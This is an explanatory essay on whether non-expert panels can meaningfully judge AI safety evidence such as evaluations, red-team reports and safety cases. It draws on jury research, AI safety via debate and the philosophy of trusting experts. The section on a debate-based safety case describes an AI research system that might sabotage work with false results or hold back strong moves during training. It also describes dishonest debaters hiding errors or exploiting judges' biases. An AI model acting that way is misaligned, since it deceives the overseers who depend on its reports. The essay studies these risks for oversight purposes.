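# Can non-expert panels judge technical evidence about whether an AI system is safe?

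## What a lay panel would be asked to judge

Suppose twelve people without technical training must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. The company argues in a report to them that the model is safe. The model failed every test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and outside specialists who spent six weeks trying to provoke harmful behaviour rarely succeeded. A critic argues in a second report that the tests were too easy and the six weeks too short. Each report is a hundred pages long, and both authors have doctorates.

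The twelve are lay judges, meaning people who must decide a technical question without training in its field. Lay judges who reach a verdict together, by vote or after discussion, form a panel. People have long asked whether juries can handle technical evidence, since jurors hear expert testimony on medicine, engineering and many other subjects. The same question now applies to AI, because companies, courts and governments have begun to put safety evidence before people who cannot check it themselves.

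### The evidence

The twelve panelists might see four kinds of evidence. The first is an *evaluation*, which tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. For example, testers might ask a model 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses and compare its score with that of trained virologists.

A *red-team report* describes deliberate attempts to make a system behave harmfully and how often they succeeded. One might record that testers tried 1,000 times to prompt a model into writing working malicious code and succeeded four times.

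An *interpretability claim* is a claim about what a model computes or represents internally, based on examining its workings. For example, researchers might claim that a certain pattern of activity appears inside a model when it states something false despite having the information to get it right. Lay judges can read the questions in an evaluation themselves, but they can examine much less of the evidence for an interpretability claim without the analyst's help.

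A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that it can offer its model as a public chatbot because the model cannot give useful help with any of the attacks that experts have listed.

The other kinds of evidence often end up inside a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) Their example sketch shows what a panel would be given. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, where an unacceptable risk is a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The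 argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, and this breaks down into claims that the model has not crossed a series of capability limits. The evidence includes an evaluation report, a report by external red-teamers and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the model's abilities. The scope covers a public release with monitoring, and the case stops applying once the model has improved by more than a set margin.

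Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. That helps a lay panel a little, since the twelve members could refuse without having to prove danger. They would still have to decide whether the argument was convincing, and some of it is not technical. Whether the model crosses a capability limit is a factual question, but test results can't settle whether one in ten million is the right threshold, because that depends on how much risk people should bear.

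*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition of a safety case from older safety-critical industries, where engineers ask for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". A case can be comprehensible without being valid. The paper points to one published framework for an AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reader could understand every line of such a document and not notice that the argument is missing.

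They also object to how AI safety cases are usually argued. Developers tend to argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers rely on design decisions that they made and documented throughout development, and treat testing as one step among many. They think a safety case without that history risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors had already decided. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism from other industries, that safety cases can give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work. Practitioners, who are not lay judges, mostly consider them effective.

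### The people who would judge it

Civil juries are the most familiar kind of lay panel, and they already decide whether technology companies designed their products safely. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their social media platforms and awarded $6 million (Stanford Law School, *Architectural Negligence*, 2026). Similar claims against AI companies are accumulating. In a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Families who blame ChatGPT for relatives' deaths have also taken the company to court in San Francisco (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Many such suits are settled or end before a judge, so only some would reach a jury.

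Jurors would then have to weigh claims about how a safeguard performed, such as one OpenAI made in the case of Adam Raine, a minor who died by suicide. OpenAI stated in its answer to the lawsuit, which AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines, trusted people and other help more than 100 times. To judge that figure, a juror would want to know how many of his messages called for such a response and what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't direct him to help.

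*Company directors and trustees* are a second kind of panel. They oversee a developer from within and may have to approve a release or review the evidence behind it. A director who is an expert in finance or law may still have no expertise in AI evaluations. *Legislators* are in much the same position when they write or amend safety rules, although they have staff to advise them and can summon witnesses.

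*Citizens' panels* are groups of ordinary residents, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who study a question and make recommendations. Several groups want them to have a role in AI governance. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and influence how fast the most powerful systems develop. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

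### Why they will see more of it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal safety controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The last promise creates six panels of company directors whose task is to read safety evidence.

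Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the committees may have little to review at their first meetings.

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. California and New York have similar disclosure laws but don't require audits. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The text that the General Assembly sent to the governor forbids the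 developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Other provisions of the law add to the flow:

- With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defined catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
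- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A court that heard such a case would have to decide whether a safety claim was misleading.
- From 2029 a state agency must send legislators a yearly report with aggregated information about safety incidents.

The twelve people will not find the answer to their question in these documents. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, and above all whether it has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the limits in the framework are wrong. Buhl and colleagues likewise argue that, in a safety case, a developer has to show both that it followed its framework and why doing so keeps risk acceptable.

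The public will also see less than the auditor does, because developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The report must still list the auditor's personnel, any conflicts of interest and the audit's methods. A lay reader could use the names and conflicts to judge the auditors, and the methods to judge their work if enough of that list is left unredacted.

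### What it would mean to judge well

People who ask whether a lay panel can "meaningfully judge" safety evidence may have any of three tests in mind.

The first is understanding, which means that panel members can correctly say what a report claims and how its authors reached that claim. A researcher can check this with a quiz.

The second is *sensitivity to quality*, which is how much more often judges accept sound evidence than flawed evidence. To measure it, researchers can show some people a sound study and others a version with a serious flaw, then compare how often each group accepts what it read. In symbols,

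sensitivity = (share of sound reports accepted) − (share of flawed reports accepted).

The third test is whether the panel reaches the right verdict, approving the model if it is safe and refusing if it is not. People care most about this test, but it is the hardest to check, because it may take years to find out whether a model was safe to release.

If a panel accepts 80% of sound reports and 75% of flawed ones, its sensitivity (the difference between the two rates) is only 5 percentage points, even if its members understand every word they read. Its approval therefore gives almost no information about whether a report is sound. If 10% of all reports are flawed, a little over 9% of the reports this panel accepts are still flawed.

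Right verdicts can mislead in the other direction. The table compares that panel with one that approves everything and one that is good at telling sound reports from flawed ones. To keep the comparison simple, every sound report in it concerns a safe model and every flawed report a dangerous one.

| Panel | Sound reports accepted | Flawed reports accepted | Sensitivity | Right verdicts if 10% of reports are flawed | Right verdicts if 50% are flawed |
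|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak discrimination | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 90% | 50% |
| Good discrimination | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% | 80% |

When flawed reports are rare, the panel that approves everything has the best record of the three, even though it can do so without reading the reports and lets through every dangerous model. The number of right verdicts is therefore a poor measure of a panel's judgment unless one also knows how many of the reports were bad. It also gives needless refusals and dangerous approvals equal weight.

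When the table's simple assumption doesn't hold, a report's soundness can also differ from the truth of its conclusion. A developer can run a careless test on a model that happens to be safe, and a panel that rejects the report has then judged the evidence correctly but reached the wrong verdict on the model. A panel might even discriminate well with little understanding of the evidence, if its members can reliably identify the trustworthy expert.

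Legitimacy is separate from all three tests. A decision is legitimate, as the term is used here, if people accept it as fairly made. Landemore wants her assembly to be representative and independent of AI companies and national governments. Those qualities might well lead people to accept its decisions, but they do not show that its members could tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. A committee of specialists might judge every report correctly and still have the public reject its decisions. A safety case can also calm people without being sound. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to treating public acceptance and soundness as the same thing on the day of the accord, when he said that developers need to make "very confident safety cases" so that people will not be anxious.

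There are three views on what lay panels can do. The first is that lay people can judge technical claims themselves, because open argument between opposing sides exposes weak evidence well enough. The second is that lay people cannot assess such claims and can only choose which expert to trust, using signs such as credentials, track record and interests. The third is that experts should determine how large a risk is and lay people should decide whether it is acceptable.

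## The view that open argument lets lay people judge technical claims

People who hold the first view can accept that the twelve panelists would never find the flaw in a hundred-page safety report by themselves. They think that if a capable critic has an incentive to find and explain the flaw, the panelists only need to follow the explanation and compare it with the company's answer. Legal scholars have long defended the jury on roughly these grounds, and AI safety researchers have since worked out a mathematical version of the argument for training AI systems.

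### The defence of juries

In *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, Hans and Saks (2018) describe the paradox that courts call expert witnesses because jurors lack the experts' knowledge, then ask those same jurors which expert is right. They still rank trials among the most rationally constructed ways to settle a factual dispute, because the alternatives also have problems. Lobbyists and constituents press their own readings of the science on legislators, and members of review panels often have prior commitments. Courts try to exclude jurors who favour one side or would gain from the result, and a trial lets each party answer every important claim the other makes. By this reasoning, twelve residents with no stake in an AI company have an advantage over the board committees that the White House accord creates, even if the directors know much more about the business.

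Jurors also pool what they know. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes research by the legal scholar Shari Diamond and her colleagues, who had video of the real deliberations of fifty civil juries in Arizona. Jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence. Arizona lets jurors question witnesses, and across the fifty trials they asked experts 257 questions. A third concerned causation, and only 5.8% (about 15) concerned credentials or experience. These jurors were attending to what the experts said and not just to who they were, although asking a good question doesn't prove that a juror could judge the answer.

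Defenders of this view also cite jury verdicts. In a 1966 study, judges who recorded how they would have decided the case agreed with the jury 78% of the time, in both criminal and civil trials. Later studies found that judges and juries disagreed about as often in simple trials as in complex ones, and Hans infers that misunderstanding is not the main cause. That inference is a little generous to juries, since most judges have no scientific training either and may misread the same evidence in the same way. Medical malpractice cases offer a better comparison. Hans and Saks report that neutral physicians who assessed such cases in confidence generally agreed with the juries.

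A jury may also need less understanding than its critics suppose. Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist whose work Hans summarises, examined thirteen long or technically difficult trials and judged eleven of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one trade secrets trial, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but they didn't need a chemist's understanding to reach a fair result.

An asbestos trial from the same set went worse. The plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, is progressive. The defence called nobody to explain how much its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as though all would become as ill as the sickest. Hans blames the lawyers' strategy, which is fair to the jurors but also means that a jury is only as reliable as the weaker advocate. Hans and Saks describe the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom jurors convicted of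 murdering his children by arson. They relied on testimony about burn patterns that later tests showed cannot distinguish arson from accident. Nobody asked a court to reconsider that testimony during twelve years of appeals, and the state executed him in 2004.

Hans and Saks concede that jurors overwhelmed by the evidence may rely on surface features, such as the number of arguments or a witness's manner. Hans, citing reviews that include Neil Vidmar and Shari Diamond's *Juries and Expert Evidence* (2001), adds that jurors name statistics and probability estimates among the hardest parts of their task. AI evaluations consist largely of such figures.

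### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a stricter form of argument in which both advocates are AI systems of equal strength. Their aim was to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers, though in the original game both may give the same one.
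3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most that was true and useful.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so neither profits from letting an error pass.

Each debater has to attack the weakest point of the previous statement, so the debate follows a single line of argument, instead of covering every consideration, until it reaches something the judge can check.

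Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help an attacker write working malicious code. Alice defends the claim by saying that testers gave the model 200 attack tasks, with an hour for each, and it completed none. Bob answers that the model did not get its hour on task 47. Alice insists that it did. They now disagree about a single run, and Bob asks the panel to open the log. It shows a start time of 14:02 and an end time of 14:04, followed by the words "time limit reached". The panel needs no technical expertise to see that the run lasted two minutes and that Bob is right.

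The panel did not have to decide whether these were the right 200 tasks or whether an hour was long enough, because Bob didn't dispute either point. He would have attacked them if he had thought them weaker than the one he chose. The log shows only that Alice's argument contains a false statement, not that the model can help an attacker. In a safety case, where the developer has to prove safety, that may be enough to send the report back.

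Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side overstated it. One bad log would then not have to discredit all 200 tests. If Alice had claimed that at least 195 of the runs lasted the full hour, Bob would have needed six bad logs to refute her. The logs must also be genuine, because debate can't settle a factual dispute if one side can forge the evidence it reveals.

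If the log had recorded a full hour, Bob would have lost, but the panel would still not have seen proof that the model is harmless, because no single log could prove that. The panel would infer it from the fact that an able critic with access to all 200 logs had found no better evidence against the model.

That inference assumes that it is, in the paper's words, "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues played, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar could call it a blade of grass but would then have to explain why there was no green just above or below it. The assumption is a hypothesis about people and questions,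 which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

### The mathematical result and what it assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which problems a judge could decide with the help of debate. A *polynomial-time* procedure takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. Computer scientists treat such procedures as practical. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the work takes. According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate of polynomial length, played perfectly, ends with the right answer.

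Write *q* for the question, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the statements, and *H* for the judge's procedure, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Alice can make an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until the judge finds for her. PSPACE is exactly the set of problems that one can put in this form with a polynomial number of turns.

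A weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone, such as how many prime numbers lie below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty divisions, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, and Alice could not have won with any false total.

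A judge may also need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (yes-or-no values), which is 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. The paper proves that a logarithmic amount of reading is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The full transcript may be enormous, though, and someone other than the judge has to search it for the error. Checking one logical step in isolation is also much easier than understanding a paragraph from the middle of a technical report.

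Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a good move. They also replace the human judge with an algorithm that applies its rule without error. For this reason, Irving and colleagues call their own theorem an analogy, and they list ways in which people might fall short. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also raises concern about such tendencies. A person might check each statement in a hundred-step debate and still lose track of the whole. Following one line of argument may also misrepresent conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues think there is some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' skill limits what debate can settle. They left the question of whether people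 reach that level to experiments.

Their own first experiment used an image classifier as the judge, trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs then argued for different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier chose the correct digit for 88.9% of images when the program arguing for a false digit had to name that digit in advance. Without that rule, the program arguing for the correct digit won only 74.4% of the time. A panel could copy the rule by making both sides put their claims in writing before a hearing. The experiment can't show how people would judge arguments in words, where an advocate can mislead in many more ways than by choosing which true pixels to reveal.

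### Errors that neither side can find

The panel in the malicious-code example relied on Bob to find the bad log if there was one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that this reliance can fail. They had run debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For instance, they made each side set out numbered claims and objections to stop evasive answers. They found no way to counter *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even when both know the conclusion is false.

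For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, yet may have no practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these assertions is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor, and modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. Any range he challenges will almost certainly be one where Alice is right.

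Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would support the false answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true. After doing this many times, the debater has probably slipped in several falsehoods without knowing which they are, and so can't give them away under questioning.

To the judge, an obfuscated argument looks almost the same as a long, honest one. Suppose a safety report makes 1,000 claims that must all hold, and one is false. A panel that checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Even in an honest report, if each of the 1,000 claims independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. So a critic who says "there is probably a mistake in here somewhere" might be right about either report, and the panel can't tell which from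 the claims it checks.

The problem greatly narrows the range of conclusions that debate can verify. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps a person can follow, however long the argument. They now think that judges can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

One difficulty is that an expert may be justified in being 90% confident of a claim and still be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may come from concepts that took years to learn, or from having seen many similar cases. A virologist might be right that a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, but have no short proof of it. If much of the knowledge relevant to AI safety is like this, a panel that decides only on what it can check will sometimes side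 against the better expert.

### A reply that moves the burden to the proponent

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) was an early attempt to make debate work for debaters with limited computing power. Its protocols let an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the proponent has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

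*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but gives the critic an easier job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which of them is false, only how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice is rewarded only if she got the direction of Bob's error right, and in proportion to its size.

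Suppose Alice has divided a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely choose a true one, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If she obscures the next level in the same way, Bob's error there shrinks to about one point. She earns almost nothing because she can't find the flaw either. An honest Alice can earn much more when Bob's doubts are unreasonable, for example by choosing a sub-claim that she can prove but that he gave only a 50% chance.

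The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win depends on two assumptions. The prover must be able to correctly answer every sub-question that might come up. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

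The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument of 100 steps has a ρ of 100 if an error in any one step would make it fail. Researchers are still studying stability, for instance in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). An early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the mistake.

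When an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose even if the argument is correct, but an estimator can still prevent a false argument from winning with computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power the estimator needs grows more than eightfold with each sub-claim added to a single step, so the prover has to divide claims into only a few parts at a time.

A panel could use the rule without the mathematics by letting a critic say "I think each of these ten claims has a one in ten chance of being wrong" and then asking the company to show which of those doubts are excessive. Companies would have reason to support a safety claim with several independent lines of evidence, because a long chain of reasoning would fail even if it were correct. But the panel would not have the theorem's guarantee, because the estimator's protection holds on average over many questions and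 a panel deciding on one release hears only one. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the protocol as empirically untested and asks researchers to try it with human participants.

### A safety case that depends on debate

Marie Buhl, who led the earlier paper on safety cases, has since worked with colleagues to set out what a developer would have to show in order to rest a safety case on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debates, with a model that imitates human judges to decide them. It would then have to defend four claims:

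- The system has learned to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
- The system will stay that accurate in use, because training continues.
- The few errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. Nobody yet knows how to confirm that a system isn't deliberately avoiding strong moves during training, such as counterarguments it would prefer people not to learn. The argument also needs a protocol that defeats obfuscation, and they were relying on prover-estimator debate to do this.

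Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases would not, and the system would learn to exploit them. Even careful judges could miss some tricks, such as a debater using a word in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each sub-claim looks right but the overall argument is wrong. Letting each side question the other about its earlier statements can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include such questioning. Buhl and colleagues also leave out questions that involve value judgments. They report that the evidence that debate helps judges comes mainly from experiments in which the debaters could see material that the judges could not.

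All of this work aims at a correct verdict, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what the judge believes about something else. A debater can usually win with any of several accurate arguments, and can choose, frame and order them for this purpose. For example, a company could win a fair argument about its malicious-code tests using only true statements, chosen to leave the panel with a high opinion of its whole safety programme. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a slant too small to affect the verdict can convey more and more as the rounds go on. They propose checking for slants that persist across rounds, which limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more work.

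## The view that lay people can only choose which expert to trust

People who hold the second view doubt that the twelve panelists can do what debate requires of them. Bob could settle the dispute over the length of a test run by opening a log, but few disputes about AI safety are that easy to check. If he says that the 200 tasks were too easy, the panel will probably have to take either his word or the company's. It is then choosing between the two experts, and it needs a reason to trust one over the other.

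### The argument for deference

The philosopher John Hardwig set out the case for deference. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He thought these beliefs were rational all the same, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. A layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without knowing what those reasons are.
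2. People without training have not done the research behind the claim and often could not do it. They cannot assess how well the expert did it, and they may not understand the result.
3. They can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is a good one.
4. They will therefore do better to accept the expert's view than to make up their own minds.

Experts also have to trust other experts for much of their own work. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. According to one of them, many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was arrived at. The same is probably true of a long AI safety report. For example, a virologist who grades a model's answers has to trust that the engineers tested the right version of the model.

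The fourth step assumes that experts are more reliable than lay people. Mizrahi disputes this in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgments under uncertainty are hardly better than chance. This seems a stronger objection to trusting experts' forecasts of what a model might do after release than to trusting their reading of test results.

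A harder problem for the panel is that its experts disagree. Hardwig concedes that a layperson then has no method for deciding, unless they can rank the experts. Asking other experts for a ranking is sensible, but it only adds to the layperson's reliance on experts. If there is no ranking, he thinks the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, admit to choosing on non-rational grounds.

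A safety panel can suspend belief more easily than most lay people, because it can refuse approval when it cannot tell which expert is right. But if it did this every time, anyone who found a dissenting expert could block any release, and dissenting experts are easy to find. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposing opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount".

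The legal scholar Scott Brewer applied the problem to court cases in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He argued that the parties to a case are owed a decision whose reasoning isn't arbitrary. Jurors who cannot follow the science have to rely on *credibility cues*, signs of trustworthiness other than the argument itself, such as credentials or a confident manner. If those cues are weak, or if judging them takes expertise, the choice between experts is close to arbitrary even when the jury happens to be right.

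### Five grounds for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) was less pessimistic in *Experts*. He identified five possible sources of evidence that a novice might use to decide which of two experts to trust more: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. A panel might face this choice if a company says its model cannot help an attacker write working malicious code and an outside tester says it can.

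**Arguments.** Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only experts can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check too. "This run lasted two minutes" is exoteric, while "these tasks resemble what real attackers do" is esoteric. He thinks a novice can learn something even from an exchange of esoteric statements. If the tester answers every point the company makes, and the company never answers her points, the best explanation may be that she knows the subject better.

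In an AI dispute, silence often has other explanations. The company may refuse to answer because the details would help attackers, and the tester may be unable to answer because the company never gave her the data. A panel should ask why a point went unanswered before drawing any conclusion. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign of mastery, but a much weaker one, because coaching can produce them. He cites Brewer's warning that a witness's manner is an especially poor guide where lawyers will pay well for a convincing one.

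**Agreement.** Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because some of them may be repeating others. Goldman shows this with a ratio that measures how far a panel should shift its opinion when expert X calls a model safe:

P(X says "safe" | the model is safe) ÷ P(X says "safe" | the model is not safe).

If expert X says "safe" for 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, hearing X say "safe" multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4. A panel that began at even odds should then be 80% confident. A second, equally good expert who independently reached the same conclusion would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A second expert who always repeats X would leave the panel at 80%, and so would a hundred more. An expert who follows X only some of the time would also leave the panel at 80%, if they follow X as often when X is wrong as when X is right.

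If ten research groups endorse a company's claim after reading the company's results, the panel may have little more than one source. Their endorsements would count for more if the groups had run their own tests, or had looked hard for errors in the company's tests and found none. The panel can ask each group which of these it did, and needs no technical training to understand the answer.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree or a professional post as a kind of agreement, since established experts award it to people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. AI evaluation is a young field with few settled methods. Credentials may help the panel dismiss a crank, but they won't help it choose between two people with doctorates in relevant subjects.

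Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' analysts were wrong, because companies may have chosen to sponsor analyses of their more promising drugs. But readers could learn very little from a favourable conclusion in a company-sponsored analysis, since only 5% of such analyses were unfavourable.

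A developer that wants to release a model has a large interest in the result, and the outside tester may have one too. She may hope the company will hire her again, or work for a group that attracts donations by finding dangers. Even under the Illinois law, the developer chooses which auditor to hire each year. When both sides have something to gain, the panel learns most from statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as a company's admission that its model failed a test.

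Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice can hardly detect them. For example, researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. In AI, such a bias could lead experts to overstate a system's dangers as easily as its safety.

Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the best evidence of all. A novice in 2000 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day could. An expert whose predictions keep coming true must know something, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others, including people they have trained.

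Judging experts by their track records works badly for claims that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing one, ten thousand times the limit in the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues. It would still have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and if it did, an expert who had called it safe would appear to have been right. Panels would do better to ask for experts' records on smaller predictions that can be checked within months, such as how soon after release users will find a way around a model's safeguards. Few experts may have such a record yet, but developers and testers could start building one by publishing their predictions before each release.

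Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". For this panel, the most useful grounds for judging a source seem to be its interests and the independence of the experts who support it. These will often give the panel reason to trust the source less, but they may not give it reason to trust a rival source more.

### Anderson's reply

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is much more confident in lay people. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she accepts that most of them cannot judge scientific claims directly, but argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge who deserves trust. She says they can do this by assessing each speaker's expertise, honesty and responsibility, and then checking whether the trustworthy experts agree.

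She ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, with the largest gains in weight for people who actively publish research in it. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and selective use of data. She considers experts responsible if they answer to other researchers, for instance by submitting their work to peer review and responding to criticism.

A layperson can check the last of these without knowing the subject. In her example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that this does not answer the palaeontologist. But if the denier had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the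 reply would still have passed the test.

Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, using only a simple web search and prominent links. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and a petition against the consensus with 31,072 claimed signatures. Only about 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those, it found one active climate researcher.

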